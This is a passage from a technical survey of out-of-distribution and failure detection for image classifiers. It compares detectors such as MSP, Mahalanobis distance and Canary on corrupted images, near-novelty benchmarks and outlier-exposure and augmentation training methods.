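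Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with corrupted images. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) notes that some studies count every changed image of a known class as known, while others count every one as novel. Wang and colleagues see a reason to raise an alarm at night, when a system can be expected to perform worse even though the categories may be familiar. Li and colleagues reply that many users would prefer a classifier that keeps working under mild changes. They add that engineers design and train networks so that such changes don't affect the predictions. A score based on those predictions therefore detects the changes poorly, and it gets worse at detecting them as the network becomes more robust.

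### Changed pictures of known classes

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced a test that counts changed pictures of known classes as known. In the ImageNet-1K version that Zhang and colleagues built for OpenOOD, the known images are 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and about 50,000 others. Of the others, 10,000 come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Another 30,000 come from ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles, such as paintings. The last 10,000 are the photographs of ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to repeat the procedure used to collect ImageNet's test set. The novel images are the same as in the standard test.

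AUROC is an average over known images, so the two published scores are enough to work out how a detector does on the changed pictures alone. If $A$ is the AUROC with ordinary photographs and $B$ the AUROC with changed ones, the full-spectrum score is

$$M = \tfrac{45}{95}\,A + \tfrac{50}{95}\,B$$

The table gives near AUROC on ImageNet-1K, with $B$ calculated from this formula. GradNorm scores an image by the size of certain gradients in the network, and SHE compares the image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. MOS trains the network with its classes sorted into broader groups.

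| Detector | Standard test ($A$) | Full-spectrum test ($M$) | Changed pictures alone ($B$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 50 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 53 |
| MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 | 60 |

MSP gives a changed picture of a known class a higher novelty score than a picture of a new class slightly more than half the time. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, MOS has the smallest drop in performance. It scores three points below MSP without the changed pictures and five points above it with them, although its network also classifies ordinary ImageNet photographs less accurately (72.8% against 76.2%). Detection of far novelty also gets worse, with MSP falling from 85.2 to 72.3 and GradNorm from 90.3 to 83.5.

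Zhang and colleagues object to these alarms because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown. They also argue that, since a system normally withholds its answer after an alarm, the detector cancels some of the benefit of a classifier that can classify blurry images correctly.

Their second reason applies only when the classifier labels the changed pictures correctly, and often it doesn't. The ResNet-50 correctly labels 76.2% of the ordinary photographs but only 54.4% of the enlarged known set, which implies about 35% accuracy on the changed pictures. So it mislabels roughly two thirds of the changed pictures that a detector is supposed to accept in the full-spectrum test. A detector that flagged exactly those pictures would be very useful, but the test would count every flag as an error.

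### What the scores respond to

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics can detect changed pictures almost perfectly. It argues that existing detectors mostly relied on such changes in appearance, though they were meant to find new classes. ImageNet-OOD allows a more direct check, because its novel objects come from the same source as the known ones. Yang and colleagues compared these objects with pictures of known classes from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. The table shows the AUROC for ranking the new objects as more novel than those pictures, averaged over 13 networks.

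| Detector | Against corrupted pictures | Against restyled pictures | Against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ASH | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

All nine detectors tested scored below 50% in the last two columns. With the nearest-neighbour score, a drawing of a known object ranks as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one about 74% of the time. MSP is the least affected in every column, but it performs close to chance.

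Yang and colleagues found that energy, ReAct and ViM detected restyled pictures more easily than new objects even when both were similarly far from ImageNet, so distance alone does not seem to explain the higher scores for drawings. (ViM combines the energy score with the size of the part of an image's features that lies outside their main directions of variation.) They measured how far each picture was from its closest ImageNet picture, using a separate network trained on other images without labels. They then divided ImageNet-R (the restyled pictures) and ImageNet-OOD (the new objects) into 100 subsets each by this distance. The result depends on one network's measure of distance, but that network had no connection to the detectors.

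A photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. A ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and energy, ReAct and ViM all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the label stayed correct and the confidence was still 98%, higher than for 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. But energy now ranked the picture as more familiar than only 83.7% of ImageNet-OOD, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%. This is one picture, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often zooming in has this effect.

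Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks had learned no classes, so a detector should have no basis for rating one picture as more familiar than another, and should score about 50%. Instead, the detectors rated severely blurred pictures as novel, and rated severely noisy pictures and the restyled pictures of ImageNet-R as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Scores on ImageNet-OOD stayed near 50%.

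Some of the response to blur therefore comes from arithmetic on pixels and doesn't require learning. It is harder to say how much of a trained detector's response has the same origin, since training changes the features a great deal. I would treat the experiment more as a warning about benchmarks than as an explanation of any one detector. If a score computed with random weights can separate two sets of images, a high AUROC on those sets isn't evidence that a detector recognises new objects.

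### Errors that pass without an alarm

A threshold that accepts 95% of known images can't catch many of a classifier's mistakes, even on clean photographs. The ResNet-50 in OpenOOD misclassifies 23.8% of these photographs, and the detector flags only 5%. Even if every flagged photograph were misclassified, about four fifths of the mistakes would go undetected.

Corruption raises both false alarms and missed errors, but not equally. A rough estimate assumes that the MSP scores of ordinary, changed and novel pictures follow normal curves of equal width. AUROCs of 76% and 47% then put the changed pictures about 1.1 standard deviations above the ordinary ones, so a threshold set on ordinary pictures flags about 29% of them. The classifier gets about 65% of the changed pictures wrong, so more than half of those errors must go unflagged. The real share is probably higher, because the same curves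 predict alarms for 32% of ImageNet-OOD, whereas MSP on a ResNet-50 flagged only 23% of it in tests by Li and colleagues.

This estimate pools all kinds of change, and researchers rarely publish alarm rates and error rates together at each severity level. Accuracy alone shows why the level matters. *SwordBench* (2026) applied 19 corruptions at five severities and measured the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from severity 3, and shot noise, which looks similar, did so from severity 4. An alarm at severity 3 could therefore be useful for Gaussian noise but a nuisance for shot noise.

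*Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) comes closest to the missing comparison. To predict the classifier's error rate from the novelty score, it plots the average score against the error rate for 95 sets of corrupted ImageNet pictures (19 corruptions at five severities each). Such an average could reveal that a camera is deteriorating before many individual pictures cross the threshold, but it can't show which pictures the classifier mislabeled.

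On single pictures, some novelty scores tend to be lower for a classifier's wrong predictions than for its correct ones. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how well 20 detectors separate the two on changed pictures. On noisy ImageNet-C pictures, Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an AUROC of 37%, so wrong predictions usually scored as more familiar than correct ones. Scaling the feature vectors to equal length, the correction that helped Müller and Hein find novel classes, raised this only to 43%. MSP reached 86% on the same pictures. A pretrained transformer with Mahalanobis distance was also the best combination on NINCO, so a developer who chose a detector for finding new classes could end up with one that is worse than guessing at finding errors.

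### Black, white and grey frames

Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of 400 synthetic images to imitate simple cases, such as a covered lens or a dead sensor. One set is the all-black frames that a ConvNeXt accepted under Mahalanobis distance. They suggest counting a detector as failing a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The table shows the percentage accepted for three of the sets, with thresholds that accept 95% of ImageNet photographs. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

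| Network and detector | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 |

ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed on several of the 17 sets with at least 21 of the 26 networks in the study. These are among the better detectors on natural photographs, and relative Mahalanobis was the most consistent detector on NINCO. MSP also missed errors, accepting 60.5% of the images from one of the other synthetic patterns on a ConvNeXt without the extra pretraining.

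Bitterwolf and colleagues leave these sets out of their averages, since averaging over dozens of harder classes would hide a failure on black frames. A few lines of code can fix this failure without a neural network by rejecting any frame in which every pixel has the same value, but this check doesn't catch frames from a partly covered lens.

### Ink on pictures of skin

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin beside a lesion before photographing it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues used such marks to study what makes a foreign object in a picture easy to detect (*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2026). They labelled the objects' colour in 11,355 images from three public collections and tested 40 detectors. They trained the main classifier to tell malignant from benign lesions, using pictures without ink, rulers or colour charts.

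Most detectors found an object more easily when its colour resembled the lesion's. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. This reverses the usual rule that inputs resembling the training data are harder to detect. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

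The photographs with red objects could have differed from those with black objects in other ways that produced the same result, so Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts and changed nothing else. They turned charts in lesion-like colours black and gave the others the average lesion colour. The effect remained for most detectors. Across the real ink and chart pictures, detectors that use hidden features scored an average of 7.1 AUROC points lower when the colour was unlike the lesion's, compared with a drop of 1.5 points for detectors that use the network's output or last features.

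The missed marks lowered the classifier's accuracy, by about 20 points for purple ink and 9 for black. The correlation between the effect on accuracy and the ease of detection was weak (0.39), so an alarm based on these scores would do little to identify the pictures the classifier had got wrong.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to the features the classifier has learned to use. In their best test, they trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, then added small squares to new X-rays. Hearts appear bright on an X-ray, and detection worsened by 6.3% as the squares went from bright to dark. When they instead trained networks on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, detection worsened by 4.3% as the squares went from dark to bright.

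The reversal is persuasive, but darkening the hearts changed both the training pictures and the feature that the classifier needed. Training two networks on the same pictures with different labels would separate the two effects. Another reason for doubt is that detectors that don't use the classifier also lost 6.8 points on average, though with wide variation, and the classifier's region of interest can't have caused that loss.

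A more specific explanation for Mahalanobis distance is that colour changes fell mostly along directions in which the features of ordinary pictures already vary a lot, and the distance gives those directions little weight. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. Anthony and colleagues found those directions with colour charts and tested the correction on ink, so it carries over to a different object. A developer would still need examples of objects in various colours and would have to guess that colour is the property that matters.

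### The case for detecting wrong predictions

If an alarm is meant to stop wrong answers, it is natural to score detectors on how well they do that. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that novelty detection researchers commonly promise to catch a classifier's failures but then test whether a detector can tell that a picture came from another dataset. Their example is a classifier for apes and bears, which may be given a corrupted picture of a bear, an ape of a breed missing from the training data, a meerkat or a house number. We can check whether the classifier labels the unfamiliar ape "ape" without having to decide whether that ape is an "outlier", which is a matter of opinion.

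Some researchers object to calling new classes "near" when they resemble known ones, because a slightly blurred picture of a bear, a known class, is even closer to the training data and can also cause an error. Benchmarks for novelty detection leave out such blurred pictures, and they give a detector credit for accepting an ordinary picture of a bear even when the classifier has labeled it an ape.

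Their preferred measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. It ranks $n$ pictures from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and averages the error rate among the accepted pictures:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{errors among the } i \text{ most confident}}{i}$$

If a classifier mislabels one of four pictures, the AURC is 0.06 when that error comes last in the ranking and 0.52 when it comes first. Lower is better. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes also gets a lower AURC, which Jaeger and colleagues want because some detectors alter the classifier's training. With AUROC alone, such a detector could look good by causing extra mistakes that are easy to spot.

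One study compared methods from four research fields on new classes, corrupted images and unfamiliar varieties of known classes. The test images included microscope slides and pictures from wildlife cameras. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) was the best method overall.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues reached a similar position from work on safety-critical systems in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They call an input out of model scope if the model gets it wrong, and warn that very good novelty detection results can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts their definition and notes that even the training data, which novelty research treats as known by definition, usually contains images the classifier gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same idea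 to camera-based aircraft landing and calls novelty "at best, a rough proxy" for a model's errors.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* describes a related 2023 proposal by Averly and Chao as a single criterion for new classes and changed pictures, based on the model's predictions. As *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) notes, whether to reject a picture then depends on the model in use. The same blurry picture of a dog may be one that a strong classifier should accept and a weak one should reject. This suits a team monitoring one system but is awkward for a shared benchmark, because the correct answers change whenever someone replaces the classifier.

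*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), a second study of aircraft landing, uses almost the same term for a different test. It defines an input as out of model scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its output has been shown to rely on. The monitor should then discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. The monitor can run without the correct answer, but a prediction can still be wrong when the usual features are present.

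### Failure detection on ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues tested their nine detectors under both definitions. For failure detection, a detector has to separate correctly labelled pictures from both misclassified ImageNet pictures and all the new objects. MSP scored 86.9%, ahead of the largest cosine similarity (84.8%), the maximum logit (84.1%), energy (83.1%), ASH (81.0%) and the nearest-neighbour score (55.0%). When corrupted pictures, restyled pictures or sketches replaced ordinary ImageNet photographs, MSP's lead over the runner-up grew from 2 points to about 4.

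The maximum logit was 0.7 points better than MSP at finding new classes but 2.8 points worse at finding failures. Both tests require the score to flag new objects, so the difference must come from the known pictures. Yang and colleagues compared the rankings and found that the two scores treat new objects almost identically, but the maximum logit rates misclassified ImageNet pictures as more familiar than MSP does. This improves its result in the test for new classes, because those pictures do show known classes, but makes it worse at catching wrong answers.

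The result also appears with video. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that recognise human actions from video and from the motion between frames. MSP found wrong predictions better than energy and the maximum logit did on three of four datasets, by 2.6 to 7.2 points of AUROC. On the fourth, a collection of kitchen videos, the three methods were within half a point of each other.

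### Why new classes still matter

Detecting failures doesn't replace detecting new classes, because the two call for different responses. A misclassified picture of a known species calls for a better classifier or a better photograph, while an unknown species needs a new label and more pictures. Yang and colleagues, whose results are among the strongest for MSP, still defend new-class detection for this reason, citing data collection and systems that keep learning after deployment. If lions were a known species and leopards a new one, a biologist using a score that couldn't separate blurred lions from leopards would have to sort through many pictures of lions to find the leopards.

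MSP's advantage over the maximum logit also depends on which errors the test contains. On ImageNet-OOD, the advantage came almost entirely from pictures of known objects, so a system that meets few misclassified known objects and many new ones would gain little from switching to MSP. Jaeger and colleagues allow for this by removing misclassified pictures of known objects when they report results on new classes, so that these errors don't obscure the results.

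The harder objection to MSP is that it accepts every error the classifier makes with high confidence, because its score is that confidence. It can still outperform other detectors on average, because the classifier is less confident in most of its errors.

### Canary and confident errors

Shin and Kim try to catch some of those confident errors without giving up what MSP does well. On a vision transformer with 768 features, a small change in the features alters MSP only if it has a component along one direction, which differs from picture to picture. Detectors such as Mahalanobis distance do use the other 767 directions, but they mostly did worse than MSP at finding errors.

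To find out why, Shin and Kim built many variants of feature scores and combined each with MSP. Used alone, a feature score improved by 5.6 AUROC points when it compared a picture with its predicted class instead of with all the training data. Combined with MSP, it improved by about 0.2 points. The feature score had mostly been measuring how well the classes separate, which MSP already captures.

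Their detector, Canary, therefore discards that part:

1. It finds the 512 main directions of variation in the features of correctly classified training pictures and removes them.
2. In what remains, it measures the distance from a new picture to its hundredth-closest training picture of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance and the MSP confidence into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, by comparing them with correctly classified validation pictures. Low values are suspicious.
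4. It combines them as $w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$.

The weight $w$ comes from ordinary validation pictures and lies between 0.70 and 0.95 on the five main networks, so MSP dominates. The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones, averaged over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, plus ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify.

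| Detector | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |
| Canary | 85.5 | 85.8 | 84.1 |

Canary gains between 0.1 and 0.9 points over MSP, and it gains most where MSP is weakest. Its main strength is consistency. Across five networks with 77 test conditions each, its AUROC was at least as good as MSP's in 379 of 385 cases and never more than 0.02 points lower. None of the 19 competing detectors was nearly as consistent.

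The table shows little progress since 2016, and its averages hide poor results on ImageNet-A. On that dataset, MSP separates a ResNet-50's errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of only 55.4%, and Canary raises this to 55.6%. On the vision transformer, the two methods reach 68.4% and 68.7%. ImageNet-A's photographs have no added noise or blur, so a check on image quality wouldn't help either.

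Shin and Kim acknowledge that Canary can't catch an error when the picture's features are typical of the wrong class, because the features then have nothing unusual in the directions it examines. Their tests contain only known classes, but a fur seal that a classifier confidently labels "sea lion" may well be an error of this kind.

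## Training with outlier examples, augmentation and generative models

Most of the detectors described so far use a classifier without retraining it. A developer who can retrain the classifier can also train it on pictures that belong to none of its classes. For the lion-and-tiger classifier, these might be photographs of dogs, houses and boats. The best-known method of this kind, outlier exposure, keeps the list of classes unchanged and trains the network to assign every class the same probability for such pictures.

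### Outlier exposure

The training loss has two parts. Write $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the network gives class $k$, and $K$ for the number of known classes:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D_{\text{known}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb E_{x'\sim \mathcal D_{\text{outlier}}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on labelled pictures of known classes. The second part, computed on outliers, is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all $K$ classes. With two classes, it is 0.69 if the network is split 50–50 and 2.31 if the network is 99% sure of one label. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second part counts relative to the first. After training, low confidence should be a better sign of novelty than before.

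Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure on three of OpenOOD's known sets. For CIFAR, they took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, and used pictures of the other 597 as training outliers. For ImageNet-200, they used the 800 ImageNet classes not in ImageNet-200. The table gives near and far AUROC, with MSP on an ordinary classifier for comparison.

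| Known set | MSP, no outliers | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 94.8 / 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 88.3 / 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 84.8 / 89.0 |

The near score of 88.3 on CIFAR-100 is the highest of any method in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the training outliers, which resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets. The score is an average of the results on Tiny ImageNet and the other near set, CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show how much the method improved on each. For example, scores of 96.6 on Tiny ImageNet and 80.0 on CIFAR-10 would average 88.3, so most of the improvement could come from Tiny ImageNet.

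Outlier exposure helps much less with far novelty. On CIFAR-100 it beats MSP by 3.7 points, but nearest neighbours (82.4) and relative Mahalanobis distance (82.9) score higher using an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. On ImageNet-200 it makes far detection slightly worse. The way a method uses the outliers also matters. Of the three other methods that trained on the same outliers for CIFAR-100, two had lower near scores than MSP and the third beat it by less than a point.

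Zhang and colleagues did not run this test on ImageNet-1K because it is hard to find training outliers that don't overlap with the test images. A developer faces a similar problem with any classifier that covers a wide range of objects.

Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered a network's accuracy by more than 10% on changed pictures of known classes, which the standard benchmark doesn't test. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using the same 597 classes of outliers. The test pictures came from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, and from two other collections that show the same kinds of object. Outlier exposure also didn't improve the detection of handwritten digits, though it did help with most of the other novel sets.

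Lower confidence alone wouldn't reduce accuracy, because the correct label can still have the highest probability at 30%. Training on outliers must therefore have changed which label ranks first. Li and colleagues argue that a network trained to be unsure about a large and varied collection of pictures becomes worse at generalising to unfamiliar views of the known classes. They report that accuracy on ordinary test pictures also fell considerably, whereas in OpenOOD it fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%. The size of this drop may depend on details of the training. Of the two groups, only Li and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on changed pictures.

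### An extra class for everything else

Outlier exposure still leaves the network with only the known labels to choose from. An alternative is to add one more label, "other", train the network to use it for outliers, and take its probability as the novelty score. Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to correct a classifier that has no option for new things, but they doubt that the training examples can represent everything that belongs under "other".

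They tested this with a deliberately small example, training a ResNet-18 on two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and an "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. They then showed it the remaining 96 classes. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other" but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like anything in the "other" class.

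Li and colleagues measured the similarity between classes by comparing their names with a language model, but names are an imperfect guide to what the pictures look like. The word "mouse" is related to "keyboard" as well as to "porcupine", though CIFAR-100's mice are all animals. Two classes of outliers is also far fewer than anyone would use in practice. But more outliers wouldn't solve the problem, because a network only has to learn enough detail to separate the known classes from the outliers it is given. If none of those outliers is a small furry animal, the network can still treat fur as good evidence of a porcupine.

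### Synthetic outliers

A developer can generate outliers close to the known classes, where detectors are weakest, instead of collecting them. VOS, an early method, models each class's features as a Gaussian distribution and draws artificial feature vectors from its edges. DreamOOD turns unlikely feature vectors into pictures with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Neither improved detection of near novelty on ImageNet-200, where VOS scored 82.5 and DreamOOD 80.6, against 83.3 for MSP on an ordinary classifier.

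In *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) argue that detectors miss inputs close to their training data because the outliers used in training differ from the known pictures in too many ways at once. If the outliers have unusual backgrounds, a detector can learn to look at backgrounds. Their method, SONA, therefore edits real training pictures to replace the object and keep the "nuisance", meaning everything that doesn't determine the class.

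Suppose the picture shows a barn and the new label is "airliner". SONA first adds a random amount of noise to the picture. A diffusion model then removes the noise, predicting at each step what the noise looks like both with a label and without one. The difference between the two predictions, $\psi$, is large in the parts of the picture that matter for the label and small elsewhere. SONA uses the largest differences to mark a semantic region $M_S$ and the smallest to mark a nuisance region $M_N$. It then steers the process with three terms:

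$$\Delta = \underbrace{-M_S^{\text{barn}}\,\psi_{\text{barn}}}_{\text{remove the barn}} + \underbrace{M_N^{\text{barn}}\,\psi_{\text{barn}}}_{\text{keep the surroundings}} + \underbrace{M_S^{\text{airliner}}\,(1-M_N^{\text{barn}})\,\psi_{\text{airliner}}}_{\text{add the airliner}}$$

The classifier trains on the originals and the edited copies together. Its loss includes an outlier-exposure term and a term that pushes the features of each edited copy away from those of its original. At test time, energy serves as the novelty score. The table shows AUROC with ImageNet-200 as the known set.

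| Training outliers | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Far average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, MSP | 80.4 | 86.3 | 90.1 |
| Real photographs, outlier exposure | 82.3 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
| DreamOOD | 75.9 | 85.4 | 92.3 |
| SONA | 87.0 | 89.8 | 95.9 |

SONA's near average is 88.4. The 79% ceiling that contamination sets on SSB-hard doesn't apply here, because it holds only when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are known. The term for keeping the surroundings contributed most to the result. Without it, the near average fell to 84.6, and when the researchers applied the new label to the whole picture, it was 82.9.

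The near sets in this test may suit SONA. SSB-hard's classes are close to those of ImageNet-1K, and Yoon and colleagues took their replacement labels from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that ImageNet-200 leaves out. Many test pictures should therefore resemble images the generator was prompted to make. When they instead took labels from LAION, a large collection of captioned web pictures, the near average fell by only a point, to 87.3. Outlier exposure with real photographs of the same 800 classes reached only 84.8, so the choice of classes alone can't explain SONA's advantage.

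Yoon and colleagues also say that SONA needs no additional dataset, but this is true only of the classifier's own training. The pictures come from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on an enormous number of captioned web images. Transferring some of what it learned to a small network is useful, but it makes for a less fair comparison with methods that use only the known images.

### Outliers at the class boundary

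A successor, *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), generates outliers near the boundaries between known classes. It moves each training picture's feature vector step by step in the direction that most increases the classification error, and counts the steps until the predicted label changes. It then selects the 5% of vectors whose labels change soonest, which are the closest to a boundary, and moves them across it and two steps further. A diffusion model turns the results into pictures, 1,000 for each class.

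With CIFAR-100 as the known set, BOOD raised the average AUROC to 97.4, from 90.2 for DreamOOD, and cut the miss rate at 95% acceptance from 40.3% to 10.7%. These figures don't measure how well it detects near novelty, because the five test sets contain house numbers, textures and scenes. In BOOD, "near the boundary" describes the training outliers, not the images the detector has to catch. On ImageNet-100, where the novel images were again limited to scenes, textures and wild species, the gain over DreamOOD was only 0.4 points.

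The boundary between two known classes is also probably the wrong place to look for near novelty. A picture halfway between a lion and a tiger already gets low confidence, so MSP would tend to reject it. But the fur seals in NINCO are hard to detect because networks place them well inside the sea lion class.

Generated outliers can ruin a detector if they are too close to the training data. In a control experiment for BOOD, Liao and colleagues generated images from feature vectors near the decision boundary without first pushing them across it. The average AUROC fell to 7.8%, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. These images presumably still showed known classes, so the network learned to treat known images as novel.

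In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) create outliers by removing the main object from a picture. Their method, SynOOD, uses a language model that accepts images to list what else is in the picture. For a panda, the list might include bamboo, a tourist and a railing. A diffusion model then gradually paints these over the panda, guided by the energy score of an ordinary classifier. Because the outliers show the panda's surroundings without the panda, they should teach a detector not to rely on the setting. It is less clear that they would help it detect a black-and-white bear of another species in the same bamboo.

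### Augmentation

Augmentation requires no outliers, because the altered training pictures keep their labels. AugMix, for example, blends several randomly altered copies of each picture. Zhang and colleagues combined six such methods with existing detectors. The table shows AUROC on ImageNet-1K for the ordinary network and four of the six methods.

| Training | MSP, near | ASH, near | ASH, far |
|---|---|---|---|
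| Ordinary | 76.0 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 82.2 | 96.1 |
| RandAugment | 76.6 | 79.8 | 95.0 |
| PixMix | 76.9 | 78.9 | 92.2 |
| StyleAugment | 75.8 | 78.2 | 94.9 |

AugMix raises ASH's score on near novelty by 4.0 points, nearly twice ASH's advantage over MSP on the ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied training images make a network rely less on features that merely happen to go with a label, such as fine patterns, which can also appear in novel images. The size of the gain is uncertain because the ImageNet-1K results have no error bars, and on ImageNet-200 AugMix improved ASH's near score by only half a point.

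A training method can also help one detector and harm another. RegMixup, which adds blends of two pictures to the training data, raised MSP's near score on ImageNet-200 from 83.3 to 84.1 but lowered ASH's from 82.4 to 79.4.

Augmentation has a clear advantage over outlier exposure on changed pictures of known classes. In the full-spectrum test, AugMix raised the near score of the SHE detector from 61.2 to 69.7 and the network's accuracy on the enlarged known set by three points. These gains make sense because AugMix trains the network to give a picture the same label after it has been changed.

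### Training recipes

Modern training recipes combine augmentation with many other techniques, usually to improve accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50s, including many trained with different augmentations, some trained on pictures altered to fool the network, and some that first learned without labels. Average detection performance tended to rise with accuracy up to the original recipe's accuracy (rank correlation 0.38), but beyond that point the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08).

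Their measurements also suggest why accuracy matters so little. Averaged over the networks and test sets, MSP separated novel images from correctly labelled known ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified known ones with only 67.7%. Raising accuracy from 76% to 80% would reduce the number of misclassified images, but if nothing else changed, this would add only about 0.9 points to the overall AUROC. A training recipe's other effects on the logits can easily outweigh that gain.

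Xiong found that newer models in the torchvision library detect novel inputs poorly mainly because they are trained with label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a little less than full probability, and mixup blends two pictures and their labels. Both reduce the largest logit more for known images than for novel ones, which brings the two groups closer together. The other augmentations in the models' training recipes made little difference.

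The detector and the recipe therefore have to suit each other. In an analysis by Krumpl and colleagues, the kind of novelty accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of recipe and detector accounted for 21%, much more than either did alone. When they left out the near-novelty datasets, the pairing's share rose to 33%. Most combinations do poorly on near novelty, so a well-chosen pairing helps less there.

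For heavily regularised networks, they recommend detectors based on distances or on statistics of the features, because these depend less on the size of the activations. One example is GRAM, which checks whether features at several layers vary together as they did in training. GRAM was among the most consistent detectors across the 56 networks, but near novelty was only one of four groups of test images in that average, alongside far novelty, pictures of digits and clothing, and synthetic patterns. In OpenOOD, GRAM scored 61.7 on the near sets for ImageNet-1K, about 14 points below MSP. A developer worried about related classes shouldn't choose a detector from the overall ranking.

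### Modelling the known images

A generative model could seem to avoid the whole problem. It learns the probability density of the known images, $p(x \mid \text{known})$, without any need for class labels or outliers, and an image with low density should be novel. The difficulty is that density is only part of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{novel} \mid x)}{P(\text{known} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x \mid \text{known})} \times \frac{P(\text{novel})}{P(\text{known})}$$

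The model gives the denominator of the first fraction on the right but no information about the numerator, which is how likely novel things are to look like $x$. A rare view of a lion may have low density and still be far more likely to be a lion than something novel.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and novel inputs follow one with mean 2. The model is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, and all three distributions have a standard deviation of 1. With $\mu = 0$, the model fits the known data perfectly and detects novel inputs with an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving $\mu$ to $-1$ makes the fit poor but raises the AUROC to 91.9%. The AUROC keeps rising as $\mu$ decreases further, up to 92.1%.

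The worse model detects novelty better only because all the novel inputs lie to the right of the known data. If they had a mean of −2 instead, the model centred at −1 would do no better than chance, while the accurate one would still reach 85.5%. The example shows that the best detector depends on where the novel inputs are, so a better fit to the known data doesn't guarantee better detection. It doesn't show that accurate density models are useless.

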